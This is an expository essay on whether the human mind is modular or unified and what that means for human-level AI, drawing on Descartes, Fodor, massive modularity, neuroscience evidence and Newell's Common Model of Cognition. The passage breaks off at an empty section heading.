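# Whether the human mind's lack of a single way of thinking affects how far AI can match human intelligence

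## The question, and four senses in which a mind can be unified

Human-level artificial intelligence means a machine that matches people in intelligence. Many researchers speak instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system as broadly capable as a person, though their definitions differ. Because the human mind sets the standard, people draw on theories about the mind when they dispute whether anyone can build such a machine, how soon, and by what route. A recurring question is whether the human mind is a single thing. Some philosophers and psychologists take it to be one general-purpose thinking device. Others hold that it consists of specialised parts, that people think in several quite different ways, or that skill in one field has little to do with skill in the next.

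The dispute is much older than computers. In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637; English translation on IntraText), René Descartes called reason "an universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, and concluded that no machine could act as people do in all the situations of life. Several recent writers start from the opposite view of the mind but draw different conclusions. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, describes human expertise as a large stock of narrow skills and infers that a machine with a large enough stock could count as generally intelligent. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also deny that human intelligence is general, but infer that AGI is the wrong goal.

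### From a claim about the mind to a claim about AI

Arguments on this subject all have three parts: a claim that the mind is or is not unified, a conclusion about AI, and a premise linking the two. Most people who argue this way leave out the linking premise.

Descartes wrote that a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action, and that it is "morally impossible" (impossible for all practical purposes) for one machine to have enough arrangements to cope with everything life brings. Without this premise, his conclusion that no machine could match human reason doesn't follow, because human reason might be as universal as he thought and a machine might be equally universal.

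Suppose someone argues that human-level AI must be a long way off because the mind consists of hundreds of specialised mechanisms. This assumes that engineers would have to reproduce those mechanisms more or less one at a time. If a single learning procedure could produce all of them given enough experience, their number would matter much less. Someone else could accept the same hundreds of mechanisms but conclude that human-level AI is close, because a specialised system is easier to build than a general reasoner. The two agree about the psychology, so more psychological research will not settle their disagreement about what it takes to build the machines.

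The online essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two views of the brain. The first, popular in evolutionary psychology, is that evolution supplied the brain with specialised modules; the second is that the brain is one general learning system. The essay suggests that these views would give very different predictions about the likely route to AGI. This is plausible only if we also assume that the way the brain acquired its abilities tells us how a machine will have to acquire them.

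An argument can also fail because a word changes meaning partway through. "Unified" has at least four senses in this literature, and "matching human intelligence" has at least three.

### Four senses of unity

*Unity of parts* concerns whether one mechanism does all the mind's work or many do. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal when one has arrowheads pointing inwards at its ends and the other has arrowheads pointing outwards. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives this as the classic illustration of a part of the mind that cannot use what the rest of the mind knows. Brain injuries also suggest that the mind has separate mechanisms, since some patients lose the ability to recognise faces while remaining otherwise normal.

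Theorists disagree about how far the mind is divided. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, reserved the word "module", roughly a specialised part that works largely on its own, for systems such as those of perception and language. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides went much further, comparing the whole mind to a "confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers" in a passage quoted in *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science*. Even if the mind has many parts, they need not be isolated. *The nature of thinking, shallow and deep* compares the mind's specialised abilities to respiration, digestion and circulation, which do different jobs but depend on one another.

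*Unity of ways of thinking* concerns how a person works something out. Most adults know the answer to six times four without working it out, but most people need steps to find 17 times 24. When asked how many windows their home has, many people picture themselves walking from room to room, while others report no picture at all. So one person can have several ways of thinking, and two people can use different ones for the same question. These differences don't show how many mechanisms the mind has. A single computer can run both a spreadsheet and a drawing program, and perhaps a single mechanism could likewise calculate at one moment and picture a room at the next.

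*Unity of ability* concerns whether people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Pupils who do well in mathematics often do well in French too, and psychologists have found that scores on mental tests of all kinds correlate positively. But expertise can be surprisingly narrow. Kilov cites a study by Nodine and Krupinski (1998) in which expert radiologists, whose job is to find small abnormalities in images, did no better than laypeople at finding Waldo in the *Where's Waldo* pictures. He also cites work showing that neurologists do poorly when diagnosing heart patients.

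These findings are compatible. The correlation describes differences between people, while the radiology study tests whether training in one task improves performance in another. Height helps in both basketball and the high jump, so across a school the two abilities will tend to go together, but a month of practising free throws won't improve anyone's jumping. Mental abilities could work the same way, with people differing in some shared advantage and training mostly improving the skill trained. Evidence that skills do not transfer is therefore not evidence against a general factor in ability, though writers on AI sometimes treat it as if it were.

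A mind has *unity of scope* if it can take on any problem. A person who has never encountered chess, knitting or tax law can take up any of them, and this kind of flexibility impressed Descartes. But nobody learns to echolocate as well as a bat, and few people can repeat a string of thirty digits after hearing it once. Fodor used the term "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that built-in limits restrict the kinds of problems people can solve, and hence what they can know. He insisted that this was a separate question from how many parts the mind has.

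He had good reason, because a single mechanism can have severe limits. Fodor's own example is the psychologist George Miller's proposal that people can hold only about seven unfamiliar items in mind at once. Without endorsing the proposal, Fodor pictures it as a box in the head from which things start to fall when someone puts in too many. Many specialized mechanisms, on the other hand, might together cover nearly everything. Being able to use any information is also different from being able to solve any problem. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* explains that for Fodor the central systems, which settle what a person believes, can draw relevant facts from anywhere in that person's knowledge. A mind with such systems may still be unable to think certain thoughts.

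Philosophers who discuss the unity of consciousness ask a different question, which is whether all of a person's experiences at one moment belong to a single consciousness.

### Three senses of matching

A machine may match people *in performance*, by getting results as good as theirs. It may match them *in learning*, by being able to pick up the same range of things from similar experience. Or it may match them *in process*, by reaching its results in the same way.

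Chess programs show the difference between performance and learning. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best human player ever, and Goldfeder and colleagues observe that writing a program that plays far better than he does is no longer particularly difficult. But a conventional chess program relies on the rules and search method its programmers gave it, and it cannot learn to play bridge, whereas Carlsen easily could.

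A conventional chess program also chooses moves differently from a strong human player. It examines enormous numbers of possible continuations, whereas the player relies heavily on patterns remembered from real games. Kilov cites Chase and Simon (1973), who found that experts' superior memory for chess positions largely disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A program stores a random position as well as a real one. The difference is one of degree, because people also calculate. Garry Kasparov beat one opponent 4–0 in ordinary play but only drew 3–3 a month later, when both players had computers to help them. He thought the computers had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

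Cognitive scientists have had terms for part of this since the 1980s. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, with the same basic operations. Weak equivalence is slightly different from equal performance, because a program that beats Carlsen does so partly by making moves he would not make, and so outperforms him without being even weakly equivalent to him. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses a similar distinction. It classes IBM's question-answering system Watson, the Go program AlphaGo and large language models as functional artefacts, which imitate what a human faculty does without the structure that does it in people.

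In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) think Pylyshyn's stricter standard is neither attainable nor desirable for AI, because brains and computers are such different machines. They propose an intermediate standard, under which two systems match if both show the same features of intelligent activity, such as making and revising attempts, even if the underlying mechanisms differ. Their test case is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts human choices in unfamiliar tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still predicts people's choices when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which a system that worked out its answers from the instructions, as people do, should not be able to do. So Centaur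 can closely match people's behaviour, but this gives little reason to think that it matches their process.

Many critics of current AI care most about matching in learning. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, sum up intelligence as "less is more", meaning that it consists in solving problems ever faster and with ever fewer resources. Kilov reports that their evidence includes people's ability to take on a new task after a few minutes of spoken instruction, when other primates need long training by trial and error. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI partly by whether the system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them. They prefer learning, in part because its speed can be measured, whereas a list of everything people can do has no end. The condition "from similar experience" matters because a program that masters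 chess by playing millions of games against itself has learned what a grandmaster learns, but with more practice than any grandmaster has had.

A further difficulty affects all three senses. People differ in upbringing, schooling and the tools available to them, so "at the level of a human" has no fixed reference point, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out. Anyone who claims that a machine matches people therefore has to specify which people, since a system can be better than the median adult at contract law and much worse than a practising solicitor.

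### Neural networks and large language models

Most of the AI systems in this debate are artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. A large network can have many billions of weights, and its response to a given input depends on them.

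Engineers give a network's weights random starting values, run an example through it and measure the error, which is how far the output lies from the one they wanted. They then compute which way a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and shift all the weights slightly in that direction. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂E/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and η is a small step size. The engineers write this procedure and choose the examples, but any rules or specialised parts in the finished network develop during training, and researchers have to look for them afterwards. One method is ablation, in which researchers disable chosen units and see which abilities suffer, much as neurologists learn from patients with brain injuries.

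A large language model is a neural network, at present usually a transformer, that engineers first train to predict text. The network takes in text split into words and pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each piece that might come next. To produce an answer, the software picks a likely piece, adds it to the text, runs the network again and repeats. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights so that outputs that scored well become more likely. They train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. Richardson and colleagues warn that these steps are an unreliable record of the computation that produced the answer, which makes them weak evidence that the model reasons as a person does.

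Developers normally leave a model's weights fixed once training ends. A user's input changes the text that the network processes but not the network itself, and the same is true of any search results or saved notes that the surrounding software adds. So a model can use new information without having learned it the way a person does.

Richardson and colleagues also argue that the books, papers and published code models are trained on are only traces of human thinking, with the false starts and abandoned drafts largely missing, and that more such text could not fill the gap. That seems too strong as a general claim. Public code archives often preserve every revision, people argue and change their minds in online forums, and in reinforcement learning a model makes attempts and gets feedback on them. But it fairly describes much of what models learn from in the first stage of training.

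The four senses of unity apply to such a model as they do to a person. One training procedure produced its single set of weights, but it may still contain specialised groups of units. Its abilities are also uneven, often in ways that would be odd in a human.

### The five arguments

Five arguments connect the mind's unity, or lack of it, to the prospects of AI. Descartes's argument is about scope. Kilov's is mainly about ability. He argues that if narrow, brittle expertise counts as intelligence in people, then for consistency it should count in machines. A third argument, that a mind with many parts is harder to reproduce, takes its premise from evolutionary psychologists such as Tooby and Cosmides. The argument from architecture is also about parts, but here the problem is how the parts of an AI system are organised. OwnYourAI's *Artificial neural network and the prospect of AGI*, a consultancy's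 summary of a philosophical article, sets out its steps. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue about scope, but reach the opposite conclusion to Descartes. The table gives each argument in its simplest form and includes the linking premise even where its defenders leave it unstated.

| Argument | Premise about the mind | Linking premise | Conclusion about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason is universal | Human reason can deal with any situation | A machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action, and cannot hold enough of them | No machine can match people across the board |
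| Specialists would be enough | Human expertise is mostly a large stock of narrow skills | What counts as general intelligence in people must count in machines | A large enough collection of specialist systems could be AGI |
| Many parts are harder to reproduce | The mind consists of a great many evolved, specialised mechanisms | Builders must reproduce those mechanisms more or less one by one | Human-level AI is difficult and probably distant |
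| The architecture is wrong | The mind is not a sealed-off module, nor a set of them | Neural networks are such modules, and a system organised so differently from the mind should not be expected to match it | Neural networks, alone or combined, should not be expected to reach human-level AI |
| Human intelligence is not general | People do well only at the range of tasks that evolution fitted them for | A goal that takes human intelligence as its model of generality makes sense only if human intelligence is general | AGI is a badly defined goal, and adaptable specialists are a better one |

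## Mental modules and how far the mind is made of them

Two of the five arguments, that many parts are harder to reproduce and that AI has the wrong architecture, depend on claims about the mind's parts. Whether those claims are true depends on what counts as a module, which psychologists and philosophers have disagreed about since the 1980s. In the strict sense, a module works without using information from the rest of the mind. In the loosest sense, it is any component with its own function, and few people would deny that the mind has modules of this kind.

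### Fodor's modules

The strict sense of "module" comes from Fodor's 1983 book, which listed nine features of modules. The examples below mostly follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system deals with one narrow subject matter | Recognising faces, or analysing the grammar of sentences |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whether or not the person wants it to | An English speaker cannot hear spoken English as mere noise |
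| Limited central accessibility | The person is unaware of its intermediate steps | A listener grasps what a sentence means but not how the sounds became words |
| Fast processing | It takes half a second or less | People can repeat speech about a quarter of a second behind the speaker |
| Informational encapsulation | It cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind | The Müller-Lyer lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them |
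| Shallow outputs | Its results are simple and cheap to compute | Vision may deliver "dog" but not "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has brain circuitry of its own | An area of the visual cortex called V4, which handles colour |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage to it causes a specific loss | Some patients stop seeing movement but are otherwise normal |
| Characteristic development | It develops in a set order and at a set pace | Children use single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24 |

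Fodor counted a system as modular if it had most of the nine features to a fair degree, so one system can be more modular than another.

The most important mark is informational encapsulation, which Fodor thought explained several of the others. An encapsulated system can use only its inputs and its own store of information while it works. The Müller-Lyer illusion persists because the visual system apparently can't use the viewer's belief that the lines are equal.

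*Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* uses as its example a visual illusion drawn by the psychologist Roger Shepard. A large monster seems to be chasing a smaller one down a corridor, although the two figures are the same size on the page. The visual system works out an object's size from the angle it takes up at the eye and from cues to its distance. The two monsters take up the same angle, but the perspective lines make one look farther away, so the visual system judges that one to be larger. This calculation would give the right answer in a real corridor. A viewer can understand all of this and still see one monster as larger.

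Fodor claimed that some mental systems have no access to relevant facts that the person already possesses. This is stronger than saying that each part of the mind has only certain inputs, which he thought was true, more or less by definition, of any box in a psychologist's flow chart. He thought the restriction makes these systems fast, because they have less to search through. It also keeps them from being swayed by hopes and expectations, and he thought that animals that saw what they wanted to see would soon die out.

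Fodor confined modules to what he called input systems, which turn signals from the senses into conclusions about the world. They include the systems that recognise shapes, colours, faces and voices, and those that analyse sentences. He took central processes, such as forming beliefs, to be non-modular, since they can draw on anything a person knows. On this account, someone looking at Shepard's drawing sees one monster as larger than the other, while believing it is no bigger, because an input system produces what they see and central processes produce what they believe.

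Even perception fits this description imperfectly. If a video shows someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", people hear "da". People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes. Defenders of modules can explain the first effect by a single speech system that takes in both sight and sound, but no obvious specialised system handles flashes and beeps together. Context affects hearing too. When experimenters remove the first sound of a word, leaving "eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence is about an axle and "peel" if it is about an orange.

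The strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion also varies between cultures. Western adults are more susceptible to it than many other people, and some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune. This is a problem for the view that the visual system develops in the same way everywhere, but it doesn't show that beliefs can affect what people see. Years of childhood experience may tune the visual system even if learning a new fact can't change what an adult sees.

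Some psychologists have claimed more direct effects of the mind on vision. In one experiment, participants who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than participants who had thrown a light one. When other experimenters asked people to report only how far away the target *looked*, the effect disappeared, which suggests that the effort had altered the throwers' judgement rather than their vision.

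The theory of predictive processing raises a more general doubt about encapsulation. It holds that higher levels of the brain constantly predict the activity of lower levels, which send back only the errors. The philosopher Andy Clark infers that the line between perceiving and thinking may vanish. Jakob Hohwy, another supporter of the theory, thinks beliefs will affect perception only when the signal is noisy or uncertain. If he is right, we should expect a clearly printed illusion to persist even when we know it is one. So encapsulation looks like a good approximation for parts of vision and a poorer one for perception as a whole.

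### Massive modularity

Cosmides and Tooby, the anthropologist Dan Sperber, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Peter Carruthers rejected the boundary that Fodor drew around modules, arguing that reasoning, planning and choosing depend on modules as well. This view is usually called massive modularity. Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, quotes some of the modules that Tooby and Cosmides proposed, including ones for recognising faces, using tools, caring for children and feeling sexual attraction.

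Massive modularity would be hard to believe if every module had to be fast, automatic and encapsulated. A family deciding whether to move house, for example, takes weeks and considers money, schools, friends and the weather. Carruthers accepts this, and in *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection* he proposes starting with the loosest everyday sense of "module", a component that has a function and is separable from the others. He compares this to a hi-fi system whose parts you can buy separately. You can have the tape deck without the CD player, or replace the tape deck with another make, and the rest still works.

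In his later book, *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), Carruthers gives up much of Fodor's notion of a module. He first drops speed, shallow outputs, innateness and strict encapsulation as requirements, then domain specificity, automatic operation and exclusive brain circuitry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this leaves two properties: damage can remove a module while sparing others, and the rest of the mind can't monitor its inner workings. He keeps encapsulation only in a weak form, which lets a module use some outside information but not all of it, whereas strict encapsulation allows none.

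Carruthers's sketch of a simple decision-making module shows how loose the resulting notion of a module is. The module takes an animal's strongest desire and searches for a belief about what would satisfy it. It checks whether the animal can do that thing here and now, and if so the animal does it. Otherwise the module looks for a further step that would make the action possible. After a fixed number of steps it stops and moves on to the next strongest desire. The module can take in beliefs about anything, so it has no special subject matter. It counts as a module because it can do only a few things with a belief and never has to survey everything the animal knows.

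Human decision-making is far more flexible, as Carruthers admits, and people can combine thoughts about horses with thoughts about beliefs whenever they like. He suggests that language combines them, since a sentence can join concepts from systems that otherwise don't communicate. He cites studies of people who have lost their bearings in a rectangular room. Children under about six rely only on the room's shape, even if one wall is brightly coloured, so they confuse corners that have the same arrangement of long and short walls. Adults normally use the colour as well. They stop while repeating speech aloud, but not while repeating a complicated rhythm. This suggests that language helps adults combine the two kinds of information, but it is far from showing that language joins thoughts in general.

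Carruthers also argues that modules are compatible with learning. Most of those he proposes exist to learn something, such as where a desert ant's food lies in relation to its nest. So it is a mistake to think of his modules as fixed instincts. He does not always claim that the whole mind is modular. In *Moderately massive modularity*, he describes its structure as "massively, but by no means wholly, modular".

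Others have loosened the notion further. In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban (2006) complain that critics attack recent theories as if they were Fodor's. They equate modularity with functional specialisation, meaning that different mechanisms do different jobs. Pinker would rather drop the metaphor. In comments published in Why Evolution Is True's *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (2020), he calls "module" misleading and says that the real issue is specialisation. Each step makes massive modularity easier to accept but less informative, because the loosest version could fit both a mind built from separate devices for each task and a mind with a handful of flexible systems.

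### The arguments from evolution

Direct evidence of modules in reasoning is thin, so defenders of massive modularity rely heavily on arguments about how the mind must have evolved.

Carruthers's argument from design starts from the fact that evolution builds complex things gradually. He argues that this is possible only if evolution can change one part without upsetting the others, so complex organisms must consist of largely independent components. Since the mind is complex and evolved, it probably consists of such components too. Just as we don't expect one organ to do the work of both the heart and the liver, he thinks we shouldn't expect one mechanism both to estimate numbers and to work out what other people are thinking.

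The philosophers James Woodward and Fiona Cowie replied in the same volume as Carruthers's chapter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of their objections is that evolution often can't change one trait alone. For example, the number of lungs we have depends on the same developmental processes that make our bodies symmetrical. Constraints on brain growth also seem to prevent one brain area from changing size independently of the rest.

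A second objection is to inferring the mind's mechanisms from the jobs it does. Woodward and Cowie take their main examples from biology in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*. Feathers first evolved to keep animals warm and later served for flight, and vertebrate limbs first evolved for swimming. If evolution constantly finds new uses for old parts, we can't work out how many mechanisms the mind has by listing its jobs. Depth perception looks like one job, but several partly separate mechanisms contribute to it. Recognising an object may also help us judge its distance.

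Carruthers had already granted that modules can share parts and that many of them are clumsy combinations of older ones. This makes his conclusion easier to defend but weakens his argument for it, because the comparison with the heart and the liver works only if separate jobs usually have separate mechanisms. *Structural flaws* (2008) also objects that a modular mind isn't necessarily the best kind, and that even if it were, this wouldn't show that evolution had produced it.

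Cosmides and Tooby offer a slightly different argument. To survive and reproduce, our ancestors repeatedly had to find food, shelter and mates. Specialised mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, so natural selection would have favoured a mind with many specialised mechanisms.

There are good reasons to take this idea seriously. A general learner that had to consider every possibility would be far too slow. Some things also seem impossible to learn without built-in assumptions. Most famously, Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with assumptions about grammar. Carruthers adds that nobody could discover within one lifetime which choices lead to many descendants, so if people tend to want things that have that effect, evolution must have provided the mechanisms that produce those desires.

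The philosopher Richard Samuels, however, pointed out that a mind could have a few general-purpose mechanisms that draw on a library of specialised programs. Similarly, a cook with one kitchen and a shelf of recipes can make the same meals as a cook with a separate kitchen for every dish, using far less equipment. The argument from ancestral problems therefore gives at most a reason to expect specialised knowledge, which doesn't require specialised mechanisms.

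Woodward and Cowie also deny that specialized modules always outperform general abilities. Which kind of mind does better depends on how quickly the environment changes, how harmful mistakes are and how many resources each mechanism takes to build. Evidence suggests that early humans lived through unstable climates and changing social conditions, where the ability to learn new things quickly would have been valuable. Evolution may also have relied partly on the environment. It might have inclined parents to create the kind of family life in which children can learn to understand other people with more general abilities, instead of giving children a module for it.

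These replies show that evolution could have produced either kind of mind, not that massive modularity is false. To find out which kind we have, we must study the mind itself. Woodward and Cowie compare trying to answer without such study to working out how an extinct bird lived from a fossil without a head. If the fossil had a skull and beak reinforced like a woodpecker's, we could guess that the bird lived in a forest and ate insects from under bark.

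### Evidence from the brain

Brain damage sometimes removes one ability and leaves the others largely intact. Some patients lose all colour vision, others the ability to see movement, and others the ability to use complex grammar. Carruthers cites a man with severe grammatical impairment who could still understand other people's thoughts and find the fault in a complicated machine. A single case like this could mislead, since the lost ability may have been the most fragile. Neuropsychologists therefore look for pairs of patients in which each has lost an ability the other kept.

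The kinds of reasoning that matter most to massive modularity separate less cleanly than Carruthers claims when he sums up the evidence as "everything dissociates from everything else". He cites research suggesting that brain damage can impair reasoning about social exchange while sparing reasoning about risks. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that problems with reasoning about social exchange come with other social impairments. Similarly, autistic people who have difficulty reading other minds often also have differences in sensory processing and in the control of attention and action.

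Another famous patient, known as H.M., shows that a part of the mind can be separate without being specialized for one subject. Surgeons removed much of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Woodward and Cowie describe how he could still recall much of his earlier life and hold new information for a few seconds, but could not form new long-term memories. People use that ability on almost any subject, and Fodor called a mechanism of this kind a horizontal faculty. Modularity in his sense is mostly about systems that work on one subject, such as face recognition, whereas H.M. is evidence for horizontal faculties.

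Brain scans of healthy people show both kinds as well. In *Functional Specificity for High-Level Linguistic Processing in the Human Brain* (2011), Evelina Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher located each participant's language regions by comparing brain responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words. Those regions responded little or not at all to arithmetic, memory tasks, tasks that required mental control, or music. For social reasoning, Rebecca Saxe and Kanwisher reported in *People Thinking about Thinking People* (2003) that an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet responds strongly to stories about what someone believes, and much less to comparable stories about physical things.

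Physical reasoning is less clearly separate. Jason Fischer, John Mikhael and colleagues (2016), in *Functional Neuroanatomy of Intuitive Physical Inference*, showed people unstable towers of blocks. Some brain regions were more active when people judged which way a tower would fall than when they judged the colours of its blocks. But these regions overlapped with what the neuroscientist John Duncan calls the multiple-demand network. This network lies mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes, and it becomes more active as many kinds of task get harder, including memory tasks, sums and spatial puzzles.

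Evidence from brain injuries supports the distinction between this network and the language regions. In *Fluid Intelligence Is Supported by the Multiple-Demand System Not the Language System*, Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) found that the amount of damage to patients' multiple-demand network predicted how much worse they had become at solving unfamiliar problems, whereas damage to the language network did not. So the brain has specialised networks and a fairly general one, and demanding thought depends heavily on the general one.

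The philosopher Michael Anderson argues that we should not expect each mental ability to have its own patch of brain. According to his theory of neural reuse, the brain constantly puts existing circuits to new uses, and most regions of any size take part in tasks from quite different domains. Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, plays a role in recognising actions, putting them in order and imagining movements, as well as in producing speech, which scientists once thought was its only function. The region usually associated with faces also responds to cars and birds.

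Some of this apparent sharing may come from studying brain regions too coarsely. When Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher mapped the brains of individual people in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* (2012), they found patches that respond specifically to language next to patches that respond to many kinds of demanding task. A study that treats Broca's area as one unit would miss this distinction.

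Mental functions can also be separate even when they share brain tissue. *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* points out that making a chair and making a canoe are different processes, though both may need the same saw. Anderson himself accepts that a system could be specialised and encapsulated without having its own brain tissue. The reuse of tissue is a problem for the claim that modules have dedicated circuitry, and it means that modules can't be counted by counting brain regions.

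A specialised region in an adult brain does not prove that evolution specified it in advance. Buller and Hardcastle accept that the adult brain is at least partly modular, but they deny that it contains many genetically specified, encapsulated systems, each handling one kind of problem. They base this denial on evidence about how the brain develops and adapts.

### How much of the dispute is about the word

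David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argue in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* that the two sides have talked past each other for decades. In their view, Fodor's modules make sense only if we describe the mind in terms of a person who has beliefs and makes decisions, because a module in his sense is a part that works outside the person's control. Evolutionary psychologists instead describe the mind as a set of mechanisms with inputs and outputs. At that level there is no separate person for a mechanism to be cut off from, because the person is what all the mechanisms together produce. Both descriptions can be right, just as vanilla can be described as a taste or as a molecule.

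They recommend that evolutionary psychologists stop using the term "modularity", at least for the foreseeable future, and speak of functional mechanisms or systems instead. They ask everyone else to specify whether they mean "intentional modularity", which concerns what lies outside the person's control, or "functional modularity", which concerns what mechanisms do. They say that if modules are simply evolved functions, massive modularity follows from Darwin's theory and is "boringly axiomatic".

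Egeland agrees that researchers should say what they mean, but denies that this dissolves the disagreement. Many people on both sides, including Tooby and Cosmides, use "module" to mean something that deals with a narrow range of subjects. We can't infer from natural selection whether all our mental mechanisms are like that, but psychologists can investigate it. He therefore wants researchers to say which of Fodor's marks they mean and to derive testable predictions from them. This is the better proposal because it leaves a question that evidence could answer. Changing the vocabulary would prevent some confusion, but it wouldn't tell us whether the mechanisms we use for bargaining also help us do geometry.

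### One set of mechanisms for all thinking

Another tradition in psychology begins with what all thinking has in common. In a 1973 essay, *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, the AI pioneer Allen Newell complained that psychologists studied one small either-or question after another, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. He doubted that the answers would ever add up to an account of how a person does anything. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he proposed that psychologists look for a single set of mechanisms that explains the whole range of human thought.

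Newell had two main reasons. The first was that a single mind has to do everything a person does. Someone who reads a question, remembers the answer and types it uses perception, memory and movement within a few seconds, and separate theories of the three leave out how they work together. The second was that it is too easy to invent a theory that fits one experiment. A theory that must explain reaction times, learning and logical reasoning with the same mechanisms is much harder to adjust to fit each result.

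His own candidate was Soar, a computer program he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. It stores long-term knowledge as if-then rules. On each cycle, the rules that fit the current situation suggest possible actions, and the program chooses one. If the rules don't settle the choice, the program treats the choice as a new problem and solves it the same way. When it succeeds, it stores the result as a new rule, so that next time it can act without repeating those steps.

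Soar could know a great deal about chess and cooking without having a module for either. It would keep both sets of rules in the same memory and apply them with the same procedure. This is close to the mind Samuels describes, with a few general mechanisms and a library of specialised programs, so people can build and test his alternative.

In *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom set out what Soar had in common with two other programs of this kind, ACT-R and Sigma. Researchers now call this shared design the Common Model of Cognition. It has separate components for perception, movement, working memory, long-term memory for facts, and long-term memory for how to do things. Working memory connects the other components. About twenty times a second, the memory for how to do things selects one action, and complicated thinking consists of long sequences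 of these steps.

Andrea Stocco, Catherine Sibert and colleagues (2021) tested the model on brain scans of 200 people doing seven different tasks. They matched each component to a brain region and calculated how well the model's pattern of connections explained the activity. It did better than six other arrangements in every task. The result is encouraging, though Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom co-wrote the paper, and doing better than six alternatives doesn't show that the model is right. The model also has too few components to show whether any of them contains smaller specialised parts.

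Newell thought the mind had distinct parts, and the Common Model has several. The model divides the mind by the job each part does, as H.M.'s case suggests we should, and any division by subject matter comes mostly from what a person has learned. This is compatible with Fodor's view of perception but not with the stronger forms of massive modularity, which claim that reasoning about each important subject has its own mechanism.

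The evidence supports the view that the mind has several parts that do different jobs, and that injury can damage some of them while sparing others. A few specialise in one subject matter, most clearly in perception and language and probably in understanding other people, and a person's beliefs have little effect on their vision. Reasoning about unfamiliar problems relies much more on general-purpose systems, which share brain tissue and information with the specialised ones. The claim that hundreds or thousands of separately evolved specialists do our reasoning goes well beyond what studies of brain damage, brain scans or evolutionary theory have established.

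## Ways of thinking that differ within one person and between people

Two people whose minds have the same parts may still work out the same sum in different ways. So anyone who demands that AI think the way people do has to say which way they mean.

### Ryle on thinking

In papers written after *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle tried to explain what someone is doing who just sits and thinks, like the figure in Rodin's *Le Penseur*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, he concluded that the question "What does thinking consist of?" has no general answer. Thinking, unlike digestion, doesn't break down into simpler processes that happen in a certain arrangement. An architect can think out a plan by moving toy bricks around. Mozart's thinking produced music to play, which nobody could translate into English or support with evidence.

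Ryle compared thinking to working, and Urmson (1970) spells out the comparison in *Polymorphous concepts*. No single activity is present in every case of work. Some jobs need tools and others don't, and a dancer uses her limbs, while a headmaster might do his job without the use of his arms. Ryle thought that purpose is often what makes an activity thinking. Muttering geometrical phrases, for example, counts as thinking when someone does it to find out whether they lead to a proof. *The Varieties of Thinking* (1987), a Stanford dissertation, rejects that part of his account.

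Ryle's comparison is a good argument against inferring a single process from a single word. Someone who says a machine can't think because it doesn't do what people do when they think has to explain what people do, and Ryle gives us reason to doubt that it is any one thing.

The variety of activities we call thinking doesn't show that people have several mechanisms for it. Dancing and running a school have no activity in common, but the same heart and lungs sustain both. Composing and calculating might likewise depend on the same brain network, and we couldn't discover this by reflecting on the word "thinking". In *Ryle Remembered*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Bernard Williams similarly complains that Ryle's late essays leave it unclear why facts about language should support conclusions about the mind. For example, Ryle denied that it makes sense to say that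 someone thinks in English, because an orator choosing words thinks about them, not in them. Williams answers that the orator may be thinking about those words in other words.

Ryle's examples also involve different tasks, so everyone might still do long multiplication in the same way. We need experiments to find out whether people use different ways of thinking on the same problem.

### Fast and slow thinking

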